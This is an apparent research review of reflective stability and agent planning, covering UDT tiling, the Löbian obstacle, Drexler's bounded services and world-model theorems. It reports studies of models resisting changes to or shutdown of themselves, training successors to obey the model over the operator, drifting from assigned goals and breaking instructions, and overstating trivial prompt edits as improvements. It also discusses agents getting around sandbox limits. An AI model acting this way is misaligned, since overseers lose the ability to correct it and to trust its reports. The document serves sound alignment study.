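UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately and may be unsure what it will choose elsewhere, which can lead it to choose badly. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and we erase its memory of the first press but tell it which attempt this is. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q), so red looks better whenever q is above 2/3. An agent that would press red for this reason would do well to change itself into one that always presses green.

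The most realistic theorem in the paper therefore needs several assumptions:

- Modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then acting in the new way.
- Each modification changes a single response and cannot trigger further modifications.
- The agent's separate decisions fit together, so it avoids traps like the one with the buttons.
- The agent knows that its later actions will come from the same decision rule, though not which actions they will be.
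- Without knowing which later action is best, it estimates the value of that action correctly or too high.

Given all this, a UDT 1.0 agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. It trusts its later decisions because of how it will make them, as the Vingean principle requires.

Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also relies on the agent's expectations about its own expectations and leaves out limits on computation. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty, because it assumes an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Demski and colleagues suggest starting from logical induction, a theory of reasoners whose beliefs become more consistent as they compute. But the early beliefs of such a reasoner can be almost anything, which is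 awkward for an agent that is supposed to honour the commitments it would have made at the beginning.

The result also doesn't rule out self-modification. An agent with no strict preference for changing itself may be indifferent, and could still make a change. The theorem doesn't depend on the agent's utility function, so an agent with a harmful goal has as little reason to change itself as one with a good goal.

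### What a trained planner would need

For reflective stability to be an issue at all, three things must be true of a planner:

- It has options that alter it or create a successor.
- It can predict how the altered agent or the successor would behave.
- It has a criterion for ranking those predictions, and the criterion covers what happens after the change.

The Sokoban network fails on all three. Its only actions are moves on the board, and its path channels represent only those moves. Suppose researchers added a square to the board that edited the network's weights whenever the player stepped on it. Training could teach the network to go there if doing so raised its reward. But researchers have found nothing in the network that could represent the edited network or compare it with the current one.

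Pacing, which gives the network time to improve its plan, is a borderline case. If the network represented its plan as unfinished and paced to finish it, it would be acting on itself in a small way. Nobody has found such a representation, and training could produce the habit without one. Sleep similarly helps a baby learn without the baby knowing it. Pacing also leaves the network's weights and its way of choosing between routes unchanged, so it would be a very limited kind of self-modification even if the network did represent what it was doing.

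### Would an AI engineer run into the Löbian obstacle?

The Löbian obstacle comes from a particular picture of how advanced AI would arise. MIRI once hoped to write a "seed", a program that works for well-understood reasons and rewrites its own code into ever more capable versions. Such a program would need to trust code whose results it could not predict. In the November 2025 essay *Considering the Relevance of Computational Uncertainty for AI Safety*, Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science, asked whether trained networks have the same difficulty. The essay came out of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's focus period "Mathematical Science of AI Safety".

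Wyeth imagines an AI software engineer that is itself a neural network. Its "source code" is trillions of numbers that nobody can make sense of, so it would struggle to improve itself by editing them. It would probably train a successor instead. It would then have to ask, as AI developers do now, whether its training produces a system with the goals it intended.

The AI engineer could not calculate in advance everything its successor would do, but Wyeth argues that this is much like ordinary scientific uncertainty. A neuroscientist who records every neuron in a brain may be unable to process the data in time to predict the person's next word. In practice, the neuroscientist is in the same position as a colleague with cruder sensors, and both can still learn by experiment. Likewise, the engineer can run its successor on test cases and study what happens inside it without proving that the successor's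 logic is sound.

Wyeth argues by induction. If people can align the first AI engineer that is more intelligent than they are, that engineer should be able to align its successor by similar means, and so on. Wyeth stresses that people must align the first one themselves, so they cannot simply leave alignment to AI. An AI engineer might eventually become capable of writing a seed of the old kind, but Wyeth doubts that this is a reason to study the Löbian obstacle now, because an aligned engineer would not rush to write one, and we would prefer that a misaligned engineer not know how to pass on its goals.

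The argument is weakest at the step from one generation to the next. Methods that worked on one system may fail on a more capable one, and small risks add up. If each engineer had a 95% chance of aligning its successor, all ten of ten generations would succeed only about 60% of the time. Still, I don't see how this objection brings back Löb's theorem. The dissolution argument seems right about the Löbian obstacle, at least for networks that train their successors, but wrong if it implies that trust is no longer a problem.

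Unlike a human, a trained agent can also run an exact copy of its own weights, which avoids the risk of training a successor with different goals. Copying is enough if the agent only needs more workers. But a copy is no more intelligent than the original, and training the copy further could change its goals.

People have debated online whether an agent with many loosely connected values would rewrite itself as a utility maximizer, though neither side had a trained system as an example. One side thought the agent would see the danger. They argued that someone who values time with their family would not put this off for years to work out a complete ranking of all possible worlds. The other side agreed that a young agent would find the conversion hard, but expected a superintelligent one to find it easy and to go ahead if the result was more effective. It might not even need to edit its code,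 since people sometimes change themselves just as thoroughly by adopting an ideology.

Demski and colleagues have reasons to study trust that do not depend on AI rewriting itself. People need to know when they can justifiably trust an AI system, and they might be able to use the same theory to find out. The theory might also describe corrigible systems, which do not interfere when people correct them or shut them down. In that case, the AI system has to trust people. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for prospective research fellows, Demski has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and now tries to model something closer to what happens in AI companies. The model contains two reasoners that follow logical induction. One represents human scientific progress and the other progress by AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second.

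### Language models that edit their own instructions

A language model cannot usually change its weights, but it can write its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the tools to do this. Each started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, test it in conversations, and then adopt it or declare that no further change was worthwhile. Stroganov asked the models to make themselves better in some runs and happier in others, and set no goal in the rest. Each model had nine runs, usually limited to 20 versions.

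| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected | Test conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped within three versions, citing no clear failures in its tests. In several runs it wrote about whether it was improving things or "rearranging deck chairs". Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still did not stop. By then it was mostly swapping words. Between versions 49 and 50 it replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", kept the same eight sections, and described the result as a significant improvement.

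A model that stops changing its prompt has, in a sense, passed the test of trust, since it could make more changes but doesn't. But the number of changes is a poor guide to whether a model's goals are stable. GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt, yet the values it stated stayed much the same. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models and persisted through even the longest run.

This persistence may have arisen because the same weights wrote every version. A model that had picked up a habit of praising honesty in training would keep writing honesty into its prompts, whether or not it was trying to preserve that value. Stroganov also notes that the study measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved when given them.

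The experiment provides little evidence about whether models would change themselves unprompted. Every run without a goal produced at least one new prompt, even though the instructions allowed the model to stop immediately. But the models had been given an empty prompt and tools for filling it. The assignment also mattered, since models chose to stop in 15 of the 18 runs without a goal but only 7 of the 18 in which they had to improve themselves.

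### Would models keep their values?

A more direct approach is to ask models about changes to their values. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and measured how much it valued a future in which it ranked them the other way round. Larger models were less willing to accept big reversals. This fits the delivery agent's reasoning, but the study measured stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the results do not show models actively resisting a change.

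Such answers can come from something other than planning. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short answers to questions about what "I" refers to. For instance, one version of each model learned that it was its weights, and another that it was its goal. Hao and Ho removed any preferences, intentions or value judgments from the training answers. They then described situations in which someone proposed to change or replace the model, and asked it to choose a response.

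| What the model learned that it was | Increase in rejecting a change that would end it, in percentage points | Made its successor a continuation of itself | Favoured its own self-description in the successor's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 45 | 11% | 77% |
| The running process | 52 | 10% | 69% |
| Its model family | 27 | 48% | 88% |
| Its goal | 8 | 44% | 77% |
| Its preferences | 24 | 43% | 67% |

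The models mostly protected what they had learned to identify with and often became more willing to give up other things. A model that identified with its weights objected to their deletion, but it accepted being shut down in 74% of cases when an identical copy would carry on its work, compared with 18% when an unrelated system would take over.

In the question about successors, the model could train its successor as a continuation of itself, as a separate system that obeyed the model first, or as a separate system that followed the human operator. Before the training on self-descriptions, the models chose the last option 96% of the time. After the training, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose it less than half the time.

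In another question, the successor could have either the model's own preferences or different ones, and none of the choices mentioned the operator's wishes. Even the untrained models passed on their own preferences 98% of the time. They seem to favour their own preferences unless they have the option of deferring to the operator.

These are answers to single hypothetical questions with a fixed list of choices. No model had access to its weights or could train anything, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the preferences carry over to actions. The source of the preferences also matters for the revival argument. In the delivery agent, goal preservation follows from planning for a distant result. Hao and Ho's training did not lengthen the models' plans and only changed how they described themselves. So a model's objection to being changed is not good evidence that it has a distant goal and has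 worked out that the change would interfere with it.

### Losing a goal without deciding to

A model may favour its current values when asked and still fail to keep a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested language-model agents whose goal was to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent agents kept to this goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too.

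Coding agents also lose some goals more easily than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), three models more readily broke instructions that conflicted with values they held strongly, such as security and privacy, than instructions that supported those values. Violations tended to increase as an agent worked, especially under pressure.

Tiling theorems concern whether an agent has a motive to change. These agents changed without apparently deciding to, so proving that they had no motive would not have prevented it. An agent could also pass the problem to a successor by handing over its working notes, mistakes included. Making agents more resistant to drift would not fully solve the problem, because, as *Inherited Goal Drift* warns, an agent that holds firmly to its goal may also be harder to correct.

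### AI systems that help build their successors

Unlike the Sokoban network, some language-model agents can take actions that affect later systems. Hao and Ho note that models increasingly generate training data for their successors, evaluate intermediate versions and steer training runs. Researchers have also built coding agents that edit their own code. Each new version takes a set of programming tests, and the researchers' system picks the next version to modify from an archive it keeps.

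These systems can also predict something about the result, since an engineer that proposes a change to a training run presumably has some idea what the change will do. But programming tests measure how well a successor performs and show little about what it would pursue in situations they don't cover. An agent would need to know that to judge whether its successor shared its goals.

It is still unknown whether these agents have their own criterion for choosing between successors. In the coding experiments, people supply the criterion, which is a test score. An agent could become extremely good at producing higher-scoring successors and have no preference about what they do after the scoring ends, as the bounded-tool view predicts. A test would need to give the agent a real choice between two training runs that score equally well, one of which produces a successor with more of the agent's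 own preferences. If the agent consistently picked that run without being told to, and although doing so made it do worse on its current task, it would be treating its successor's goals as relevant to its plans.

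## What changes when a planner handles more goals and longer tasks

An agent that did worse on its current task to shape its successor would be planning beyond the work people had given it. On the bounded-tool view, planners have no reason to do this, because people set the goal, the available actions and when the task ends. This description fits a Sokoban-playing agent well, but it is less clear that it fits a language-model agent, which can receive almost any goal and work on it for hours.

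### Powerful search inside a bounded task

Drexler (2019) gave the fullest defence of the bounded-tool view in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a task and stops. His main example is machine translation. To translate well, a system needs to know about sports, chemistry, history and what motivates people, but its task is still to turn one string of text into another. The task ends once the text is translated, and a more intelligent system would translate better without its task becoming any longer.

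The argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that how intelligent a system is places almost no restriction on what its goal can be. People often cite it to warn that a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that it also allows very intelligent systems whose goals are limited in scope and duration. Such a system would waste effort by acquiring resources or protecting its future existence, since the benefits would come after the task was over. It also doesn't have to improve itself. Building a better translator, for example, is a separate task that people can give to a separate system.

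Drexler also argues that stronger optimization can make a system safer. If training penalizes computation and side effects, it should remove abilities that the task does not require, including the ability to plan for anything else. He compares this to designing a race car, which gives up room for passengers to gain speed.

A narrow goal does not by itself make a planner safe. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Ordinary chess programs are harmless partly because they can only choose legal moves and must choose them within a time limit.

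It also matters how a system finds its solutions. In *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge distinguishes direct optimizers from amortized ones. A direct optimizer works out a response when it meets a problem, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer has learned from many solved problems to go straight from a problem to a solution. The learning takes a lot of computation, but it is spread over all the later uses, each of which takes little.

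An expanded version, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, argues that direct and amortized optimizers differ in safety. Given enough computing power, a direct optimizer can do things completely unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer generalizes from its training, so its behaviour should usually stay close to what it learned. Millidge thinks the old alignment theory was mostly about direct optimizers, whereas most neural networks are amortized. Many systems combine the two, such as the Go program AlphaGo, which uses learned judgments to guide its search. Millidge expects, with considerable uncertainty, that advanced AI will also be a mixture, but mostly amortized.

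The Sokoban network shows that an amortized optimizer can contain a direct one. It learned in training to choose a move from a picture of the board, and it does this by building and comparing paths for each new level. Its direct optimization is limited, however, because the paths fade on very large boards, where a tree search would only need more time.

Millidge thought that a powerful search would be hard to fit into a single forward pass of a network without recurrence, but that it could form across several passes if earlier passes wrote down information for later ones. Language-model agents that write and revise plans work in roughly this way. Even if each pass only generalizes from training, the whole series can try out options and arrive at something new. This weakens the case for expecting an agent to stay close to familiar behaviour just because the model inside it is amortized.

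The strongest version of the bounded-tool view, however, is compatible with a planner that searches directly and very well, because it relies on limits set from outside the search. For example, even a perfect chess search will never select bribing the opponent, because it searches only over chess moves.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

The range of goals a system can handle affects what it has to learn. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves this for agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it.

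A goal in their framework is a sequence of subgoals, and the goal depth n is the number of subgoals. If a cleaning robot has to clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to its charger, its goal has depth three. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer, and its depth is then the number of subgoals in the longest alternative. Depth does not measure time, so a coding agent with a four-step list of repairs has a goal of depth four whether the work takes ten minutes or two days.

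The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The world model consists of transition probabilities. Each one, written P, is the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The first theorem states that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

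|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound gives these values:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The first value is useless because a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. At a depth of 51, the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The last row describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but if it does so on goals with 501 subgoals, its choices still contain an accurate model.

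Rare events are an exception. If an event happens 1% of the time, the error bound for a perfect agent at a depth of 51 is 0.02, twice the event's probability. An agent can therefore be very competent without having learned how often rare events happen.

### How either-or goals reveal the model

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on what will happen. Suppose a robot stands near a stiff door that opens 30% of the time when the robot pushes it, and then closes again. We want to find this number from the robot's choices. We give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

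- Press button A, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Press button B, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of the two. We repeat the question with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
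| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

A perfect agent switches from B to A when k reaches 3, so we estimate the probability as 3/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse button as long as that button's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. More pushes make the estimate more precise but the goal deeper. Ten pushes require a depth of 21, since the robot has to press a button and then, for each push, get into position and obtain the right result.

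We can recover the whole model by repeating this for every action and state. The method doesn't use the agent's weights or activations, so it would work even if a company kept them secret. Richens and colleagues hope people could use such models to check an agent's plans, because the models become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found that simpler goals are enough. We can ask the robot to bet either that the door will open on the next push or that it will stay shut several times in a row. A perfect agent bets on three failures (probability 0.34) but not on four (0.24). Only probabilities of opening between about 0.28 and 0.32 fit both choices. Far fewer goals have this simple form, so the theorem also applies to less general agents.

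Richens and colleagues tested their method in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience and queried them with goals up to a depth of 50. The method's average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. It worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. But the researchers had built these agents with an explicit world model, which the method recovered without having access to it. The experiment therefore tests the recovery method, not whether a model-free network would learn a model by itself.

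### Agents that care only about the next step

A second theorem shows that an agent can be perfect without containing a world model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action.

Suppose a robot must open a door with its next action, and two buttons are equally likely to open it. Pressing either button is optimal whether they work 10% of the time or 90%, so the robot never has to learn which, and we can't infer it from its choices. With an either-or goal that involves several pushes, the robot has to judge how often the door will open before it commits to one option.

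The theorem shows only that a short-sighted agent doesn't need a world model to succeed, so the agent may still have learned one for some other reason. This result gives the bounded-tool view some support for planners with shallow goals, but none for agents that succeed at many goals with long chains of subgoals.

### A world model without a utility function

The first theorem shows that an agent must know how its world works, but it does not show that the agent has preferences of its own. People supply the goals, and they could ask the robot to hold the door open on Monday and keep it shut on Tuesday. A good robot would do both. For each goal, a perfect agent maximizes a utility function that equals 1 if it achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. The theorem does not combine the functions for different goals into one ranking, or imply that the robot would prefer one request to another.

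Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, without imposing axioms of rationality. They contrast this with a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives a utility function and a set of beliefs for any agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms. Those beliefs need not be true, and it may even be possible to assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Richens and colleagues' theorem instead recovers true facts about the world but no utilities.

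The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. Researchers have traced how the Sokoban network plans, but the theorem doesn't cover that network. It requires an agent that can be given different goals, and nobody can give the Sokoban network a new one, such as pushing every box into a corner. It also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and in Sokoban a box in a corner can't be moved out.

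Language-model agents handle many goals, but their environments don't meet the theorem's conditions either. The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can see completely and whose rules never change. An agent working on a company's computers sees only part of the system, people also change the system, and a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

Cifuentes removed the assumption that the agent sees everything and covered agents that choose partly at random. The result then requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between two alternatives gets at least half the best possible result, and its choice reveals nothing. Oddly, because these goals have no deadline, an agent can do as well as possible after its first choice by moving at random until the required events occur. It may even achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes warns that the result might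 fail if the agent also had to be quick, as real agents usually must.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) questions whether any agent could be competent at every goal in a world much larger than itself. It argues that real capability is local, and that an agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions that matter for what it does well. This seems a better description of a language-model agent, which may have a detailed model of how a programming tool behaves and only a vague one of how an office will react to a new policy.

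These results weaken one of Drexler's two main arguments, the race-car argument, as the range of goals grows. Training for one narrow task can remove everything unrelated to it, but an agent that succeeds at many deep goals must also learn facts that are useful for other goals, including ones it wasn't trained for. The results don't affect his translation argument, because knowing a lot about the world doesn't give a system a reason to change it. But a general agent's safety depends more on the limits people set, and less on its lack of ability, than a narrow agent's does.

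### Which limits still hold

Four limits keep the Sokoban network's planning local. The comparison below shows how far each applies to a language-model agent that can run commands on a computer.

| Limit | Sokoban network | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Holds. Training set one goal for every level. | Holds only within a task, and not reliably. People give it new goals in words. |
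| Fixed actions | Holds. It can move in four directions. | Holds only on paper. It has a list of tools, but one of them may be able to run any program. |
| Fixed end | Holds. Nothing after the level affects the result. | Depends on the setting. People can stop the agent, but its effects may continue. |
| Fixed concepts | Holds during play. | Holds partly. Its weights usually stay fixed, but what its activations represent can shift. |

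The Sokoban network never has to interpret a request. When a person asks an agent to speed up a website, the person has chosen the goal, but the agent has to decide what counts as faster and which subgoals to pursue. Agents can also drift from their instructions, as the simulated fund managers did after reading a weaker agent's record.

**Actions.** The chess search could choose only from a complete list of moves, so it could not bribe its opponent. A Sokoban player can move in only four directions, and nothing it does can add another. An agent with access to a command line can write new programs, which can do things that nobody considered when they gave it access. People can restrict the agent by isolating the computer or requiring approval for certain commands, but these restrictions work only as long as the agent can't get around them.

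Developers can limit an agent to an hour or a fixed budget, but unlike a Sokoban level, the world continues after the agent stops. The agent may leave behind a running program, a changed file or notes for the next agent. An agent that ignores everything after its deadline would treat these as side effects, but stopping an agent on time does not guarantee that it evaluates outcomes this way. A deadline also limits an agent less when the task is long, because an agent that works for days has many opportunities to benefit from extra access or resources before it finishes.

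**Concepts.** This limit is the most similar for the two systems, but developers regularly train new versions of a language model. A new version that is given the old version's notes and unfinished tasks may interpret the goal in those notes differently.

In Drexler's services, people deliberately keep all these limits in place. That is a reasonable way to build AI, but people won't build every agent that way. Drexler accepts that someone could combine services into a complete agent, and he calls the accidental emergence of agent-like behaviour a real concern.

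### Do the problems depend on utility maximization?

A defender of the old theory can accept that language-model agents have no single utility function and still think the problems it raises apply. John Wentworth took this position in the discussion under *A simple toy coherence theorem*. He uses utility maximization mainly because it makes various problems easy to illustrate. He thinks the problems usually remain if that assumption is dropped, but are "a lot less legible without a mathematical framework".

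An agent without a complete utility function can still pursue one harmful outcome, have its goal shift as its concepts change, or pass on its preferences to a successor.

But Wentworth's comment does not cover the problems one by one, and some carry over more fully than others. The Löbian obstacle, for instance, does not carry over to agents that train and test their successors. If a problem no longer depends on the original assumptions, the original proofs no longer support it. Anyone who claims it applies to a particular system has to restate it for that system and look for evidence.

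One participant in the discussion suggested restating the worry about coherence as the claim that systems are dangerous if they act on preferences about the distant future, rather than as a warning about utility maximizers. The participant would then ask whether people are likely to build such systems.

The restated version is also hard to test. Suppose an agent goes to prize room A when it enters a building by the front door and to prize room B when it enters by the side door, although it could reach either room from either door. These choices are inconsistent if the agent cares only about which room it ends up in, but both may be right if it also values walking straight ahead. Wentworth agreed that researchers cannot use the theorem to detect an inconsistency when each state includes the route that led to it. A language-model agent that logs everything it does never returns to the same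 state, so researchers would have to decide beforehand which differences between states to ignore. Otherwise they could attribute any apparent inconsistency to one of those differences.

Researchers could run such tests by relaxing one of the four limits at a time and leaving the others in place. For example, they could give an agent a series of coding tasks, each offering a way to gain computing time that it could use only after the task was over. In one version, the agent would know that nothing followed, and in the other, it would know that it would continue with related work, though nobody would have asked it to prepare.

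If the agent ignored the offer in both versions, its planning would seem to stay within the assigned task even when there was something beyond it to plan for. If it accepted only when more work followed, the fixed end had been keeping its plans short, and results from isolated tasks would poorly predict its behavior in continuous use. If it accepted in both versions, it might have learned to take whatever it is offered, like the model that kept collecting useless keys. To check, the researchers could make accepting the computing time worsen the agent's result on the current task and see whether it still accepted.
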